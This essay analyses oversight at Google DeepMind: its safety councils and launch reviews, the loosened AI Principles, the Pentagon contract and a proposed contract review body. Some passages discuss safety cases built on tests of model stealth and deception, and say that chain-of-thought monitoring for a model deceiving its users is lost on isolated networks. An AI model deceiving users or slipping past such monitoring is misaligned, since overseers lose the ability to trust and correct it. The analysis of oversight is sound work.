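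The reviewers liked that the case was unusually explicit about its own structure and weak points, and that DeepMind had released its tests for others to use. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as exploratory research. This is the most important finding for judging the RSC, because the flaws in the argument matter far more if the people who approved the release relied on it.

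Several of the problems concerned scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1bn, kills 100 to 1,000 people or causes thousands of casualties. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and control of Android, Chrome and Gmail. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that a working system might have. DeepMind was also trying to make its models more capable in ways that could undermine the case, but had not explained what change in behaviour would invalidate it.

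The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2bn or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460m. In both cases, nobody had hidden the bad change, and ordinary checks failed to catch it.

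The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1bn threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. The CrowdStrike loss easily exceeds the threshold, and one counterexample is enough to show that harm on this scale doesn't require skilled deception. The objection means that DeepMind's stealth tests alone can't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, though it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

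Barrett and colleagues were judging a published paper, and the RSC may have seen better evidence. Still, with about four months of one person's work, mostly from public documents, they found serious gaps in an argument that DeepMind had thought good enough to publish. This is a fair case for letting outsiders see more of what the council sees.

### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

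In February 2026, Google identified the body that approves its models as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which reviews model launches and "approves model releases" (Google, *Progress Report*, 2026). Applications built on the models go through separate risk reviews and launch forums. The forum can presumably also refuse releases, so its power is firmer than the RSC's was in most earlier descriptions. But Google did not name the forum's members or describe any launch the forum had turned down.

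The report mentions neither the RSC nor the ASC. The forum might be the RSC under another name, or its replacement. It is more probably a separate group that the RSC advises, because somebody had to make the release decisions that the RSC was informing in 2025.

The report's main example is Gemini 3. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It also published a report comparing the model with the thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework and explaining "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". This gives outsiders reasons they can dispute, which they did not have for AlphaFold 3. The example still does not identify who "we" are or describe the forum's deliberations.

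Google also introduced the AGI Futures Council, which consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety, scientific projects, international standards and how to spread the benefits widely. Judging by what Google DeepMind has published, it does better than the RSC or the ASC on one of the five questions about independence, because directors sit on it and hear its discussions directly. But the managers also take part, so a director who wanted to know whether they were playing down a risk would need another source of information. The council complements the launch reviews but does not carry them out, so it offers no obvious way to appeal against the approval of a particular model.

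### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contained messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer and first-named author of the 2022 post on AlphaFold's release, took over the laboratory. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

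Hassabis had concluded after Project Mario that being one of Google's decision-makers would do more for safety than a formal structure. His new role tests that idea. He wrote that he would work closely with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu, so he may have more influence over Alphabet's long-term plans than before. But he no longer runs the organisation that releases the models, and he is easier to overrule as an adviser than he was as chief executive.

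The handover also came at an awkward time to argue for delaying a launch. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months behind its June target and that several leading researchers had left, including John Jumper, who went to Anthropic. Pichai told staff that the company had to "continue to move fast".

Later that month, news reports said Google was moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September and reported worries inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks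 fears over AI safety* added that people feared the team would lose access.

In April 2024 Google had moved staff in the opposite direction, bringing responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). By that reasoning, the 2026 move takes people further from the models they have to examine.

The move may make it easier for reviewers to criticise Google DeepMind's models, because they no longer answer to its head. But global affairs staff also have reason to prefer good news, because they have to defend the company to governments. If the 90 people include those who write the Ethics and Safety Assessments, the RSC now depends on another department for much of its evidence.

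Neither the messages from Pichai and Hassabis nor Nolan's report on the change of leadership mentioned either council. In late November 2026 the responsibility page still listed Ibrahim and King as the RSC's chairs and Legg as the leader of the ASC. That is some evidence that both councils survived, though companies do not always update such pages promptly after a reorganisation.

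## The revised AI Principles, the Pentagon contract and calls for independent review, 2025 to 2026

The RSC checks Google DeepMind's work against the AI Principles, so its grounds for objecting to a project depend on those principles. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 version with a much looser one. In April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, and some employees concluded that they needed reviewers whom the company could not quietly overrule.

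### The end of the listed prohibitions

The new principles drop the 2018 list of applications Google would not pursue, which included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

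Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI* (2025), a blog post that did not mention weapons or surveillance. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology nearly as common as mobile phones, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published their own guidance. They added that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to protect people, promote growth and support national security.

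These are good reasons to work with governments, which the 2018 principles already allowed, but weaker reasons to drop the prohibitions. A democracy that respects human rights should not need surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The argument from competition applies to weapons, since a country could lose a war if its best AI companies refused to arm it, but Hassabis and Manyika did not say this explicitly.

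Human rights groups and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023, objected to the revision. Hinton said he was "very disappointed".

In place of the list, the post says Google assesses whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google also considers whether the work needs bespoke research or relies on widely available, general-purpose technology.

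In a later interview, Hassabis defended the revision by saying that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." In his view, the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that the claim that nothing had changed cannot be true, because Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the prohibitions.

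Hassabis is right that the test is old. The first of the earlier principles, which Google reprinted in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), already made the decision to proceed depend on the "overall likely benefit". But in the 2018 text Google ruled out weapons however large the benefit, so reviewers did not apply the test to them. Google later changed this, and Hassabis said in the same answer that "we've updated things recently".

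The change makes a reviewer's job harder. Under the 2018 principles, for example, an RSC member could object to software that chooses targets for a drone simply by showing that it was a weapon, and a manager who wanted to go ahead would have had to defend breaking a published rule. Under the new principles, the member has to argue that the harm is too large compared with the benefits, and the team building the software can dispute every estimate. Turner objects that a principle should be a commitment made in advance: "One cannot violate a 'principle' of 'I'll decide when I see it.'" Losing a clear rule matters more for a council that mostly gives advice than for one with a veto, because the rule gives that advice some force.

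The old prohibitions had gaps too. The weapons ban covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and Google could have argued that a general-purpose model such as Gemini didn't meet that definition. A test of benefits against risks avoids this gap because it applies to every project, but reviewers can only weigh the harm if they know how the customer will use the model.

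In the same post, Google announced a more detailed Frontier Safety Framework, with new material on securing models against theft and on AI that deliberately undermines human control. After these changes, Google's reviewers had more precise rules for judging whether a model was dangerous, but they no longer had their clearest rules about dangerous customers.

### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed a deal that it said kept the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Google's agreement became public in late April, just after more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work.

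The contract itself is not public. According to the press reports that Turner quotes, it has four main terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must help to adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Neither party intends the AI for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human oversight, and the contract adds that it "should not" serve those purposes.
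- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

The clearest obligation is on Google, which must help change the settings. Turner points out that the "should not" in the third term, which looks like a limit on the Pentagon, isn't binding. Even a binding version would have left the Pentagon a lot of room, because it covers only domestic surveillance and does not define "appropriate" oversight. Other clauses may add protections that nobody has reported. From what is known, though, the contract records what the parties intend and gives Google no way to enforce it.

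Google's managers told staff that the company was providing its commercial models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. They called this a responsible way to support national security. This description suggests that Google could check the requests. Turner thinks that is misleading, because a classified network would not send military secrets to Google's ordinary servers. He guesses that Google installs its models in the military's own secure data centres.

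If he is right, the arrangement also makes it harder to catch a model deceiving its users, which is the kind of problem the ASC exists to study. One way to catch such deception is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff could not do this on an isolated military network, and Turner doubts that the military would have qualified people doing it instead.

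Nothing public shows that the RSC, the Launch Review forum or any other body reviewed the agreement. Turner's long account of the months before it mentions no such review. The councils may not have reviewed the deal because they usually review research and new models, and this was a sale of existing models to a new customer. Google says it separately reviews applications built on its models, but it has not said whether a government contract counts as an application. If it doesn't, a model could pass every review before launch and then go to a customer whose plans no reviewer had considered.

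Staff heard little about the deal. Turner learned of it at 11.45 one night from a group on the messaging app Signal. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that many colleagues were still unaware of it, because Google had never clearly said that it was negotiating a deal or had signed one. The researcher worried that the systems that employees had worked to improve might now cause harm in ways they could not see or verify.

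### The drone contest

Google had withdrawn from a $100m Pentagon contest only weeks earlier, on 11 February 2026. The contest was to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice, and Google's proposal had been among those that advanced. Bloomberg News, in a report that Turner quotes, had seen records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing".

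Turner concedes that Google evidently has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes, on some projects". The withdrawal is better evidence of a review stopping a project than anything in the company's own posts about the RSC. But the report does not identify the reviewers, who may have had no connection with the RSC, and the review may not have caused the withdrawal. Google had submitted its proposal a few weeks before it pulled out, so the objection either came late or took time to prevail.

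If the ethics review was decisive, Google's official reason hid one of the few cases that could have persuaded critics that its reviewers had power. Staff also could not cite an unexplained refusal as a precedent when the next contract came up.

According to the 2025 post, reviewers should consider whether a project needs bespoke work or relies on general-purpose technology, which may explain why Google left the drone contest but signed the larger agreement two months later. The drone system would have been bespoke, and its purpose was obvious. The Pentagon agreement covers general-purpose models that Google already sells. The distinction makes some sense, because a company is more responsible for a weapon it designs than for a product that a customer misuses. But as a result, the broadest contracts, whose harms are the hardest to foresee, may get the easiest reviews. Turner similarly argues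 that Google cannot weigh benefits against harms if it does not know what the "lawful purposes" will be.

### Turner's Review Body

Turner had spent the spring trying to prevent the agreement. He and some friends gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for reviewing military contracts and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Some of their junior colleagues liked the proposal but said an answer would take months, and the senior staff never gave him one. Google signed the agreement within the month.

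Turner later published a general version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). It requires a human to exercise appropriate control over each decision to use force, and it bars governments from using the company's AI to profile people in bulk data unless those people are already under investigation. A seven-person Defense AI Review Body would judge contracts against these standards. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that work with defence customers, and one would be an expert from another field, such as a lawyer specialising in armed conflict.

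The five questions about independence bring out how this body would differ from the RSC.

| Question | Turner's Review Body | The RSC |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The chief scientist, after consulting other executives. Only the chief scientist can remove a member early, and has to explain why in writing. | Google DeepMind has not said. The members are senior leaders who rotate. |
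| To whom do they answer? | The chief scientist. Six of the seven can send a disputed finding to a committee of the board, or five if it concerns the use of force. | Google DeepMind has not said. Its chief operating officer is a co-chair. |
| Can the body stop a project? | No. It can hold a contract briefly, and executives must then correct any breach it finds or explain in writing why they are going ahead. | Probably not. Most of the company's descriptions have it advising or informing decisions. |
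| Do outsiders see the findings? | No, but the company's AI employees see a yearly count of findings and of the times executives overrode them. | No. The company mentions some reviews but does not publish the council's advice. |
| Can the company dissolve it quietly? | No. AI employees get 30 days' notice and a list of unresolved findings. | Nothing public prevents it. |

Turner's body would have little more power than the RSC appears to have. It would get ten business days to review a contract and could extend the review by another ten, so it could delay a deal by about four weeks. If it had issued no finding by then, the contract could go ahead. Its only real veto would be over removing the monitoring tools the company would use to detect misuse.

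The important differences are in the last two rows. An employee who joined in 2030 could look up how often executives had rejected the reviewers' findings, but could not do that for the RSC. The notice rule also covers slower ways of weakening the body, such as cutting its budget or leaving seats empty. Staff assigned to a project could ask whether executives had overridden a finding against it. If so, the company could not make them keep working on the project as a condition of employment.

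The reports would show how many findings executives overrode but not why, because Turner would protect the deliberations with legal privilege to make the plan more acceptable to the company. The public would see none of this unless someone leaked it.

The plan also depends heavily on one person. Turner wanted Dean to lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea and left Google in August 2026. Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist at about the same time. Turner had planned for such a departure. If the chief scientist leaves, the powers pass to the body's chair, who can then appoint new members. Without that clause, control of the body might have gone to Hassabis, who doubts that such bodies work.

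The Framework would have ruled out the deal Google signed. It allows models on isolated networks only for tasks such as translation and logistics, and only after the company removes the models' ability to help with targeting or profiling. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused these terms. In practice he was asking Google to give up the contract, which may explain why there was so little enthusiasm for a proposed advisory committee.

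### Trust and formal structures

Hassabis doubts such committees. He told his biographer, Mallaby, that even a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that a charter written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits, so he chose to win the trust of Google's decision-makers instead.

There are good arguments for this. A board's formal powers are useless if its members lack the courage or information to use them, and a company that resents its board can usually wait for it to fail. When Google wrote its 2018 principles, it could not have known that within a few years a single model would write poetry, find software bugs and help plan military operations. An executive the chief executive trusts can respond to such changes immediately, and can raise doubts in private that would look disloyal in public. Even Turner's two standards need a carefully drawn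 exception for missile defence and guidelines that the reviewers update every year.

Turner replies that an executive with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board member, with worse incentives and no transparency. Executives own shares, have friends among their colleagues and tie their self-image to the company. He adds that Hassabis had such a seat, and the Pentagon agreement still contained no binding concession to employees who raised ethical concerns. Turner says Andreas Kirsch, who was still a research scientist at Google DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*.

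The Pentagon agreement is strong but not conclusive evidence against relying on trust. Turner admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and quiet influence may have helped to end the drone bid. But employees cannot see such influence, so they have little basis for the trust Hassabis asks of them.

Hassabis's objection to boards also has little force against Turner's particular plan. Executives would still make the decision, so the Review Body would only need to keep count, not do the right thing in a crisis. Hassabis could have kept his say in decisions and had the Review Body as well.

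Personal commitments also proved hard to rely on. In 2018 Google DeepMind, Hassabis, Dean and Legg, who leads the ASC, signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), Turner argues that those who signed should explain how staying at the company fits the pledge, say they no longer hold it, or leave. A signatory could reasonably answer that selling a general-purpose model is different from building a weapon, but that defence is much weaker when the seller has given up any right to refuse a use.

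Hassabis does support some formal oversight. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he has called for a standards body within the US government to govern the leading AI companies, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Rules that applied to every company would remove one of the best arguments against restraint, which is that a less scrupulous rival will take the contract. But a body inside the US government would be poorly placed to restrain the Pentagon.

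### Resignations and the union campaign

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. He knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on making power grids more efficient, also resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's work for the Israeli military as well as the Pentagon. In her resignation letter she called the race to deploy AI agents in present-day society "a terrible idea". A better contract review might have kept Turner at the company for a while, but Liguori's objection went well beyond contracts.

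Other employees stayed, and in May 2026 staff in Britain asked Google DeepMind to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the company to restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics oversight body, and let individuals refuse on moral grounds to contribute to a project. A right to refuse would be useful even if the oversight body proved weak, because employees could use it without the reviewers' agreement.

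The company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (AFP, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). In November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which decides disputed recognition claims in Britain and can order a ballot.

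On 1 December the vote had not yet taken place. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that the unions could represent about 1,200 people in the London office if a majority of those voting supported them, and that organisers hoped more than half of the staff would take part. Winning would legally oblige Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but the company could still refuse to discuss who reviews its contracts. The unions would therefore have to secure an ethics body through pressure from organised employees.
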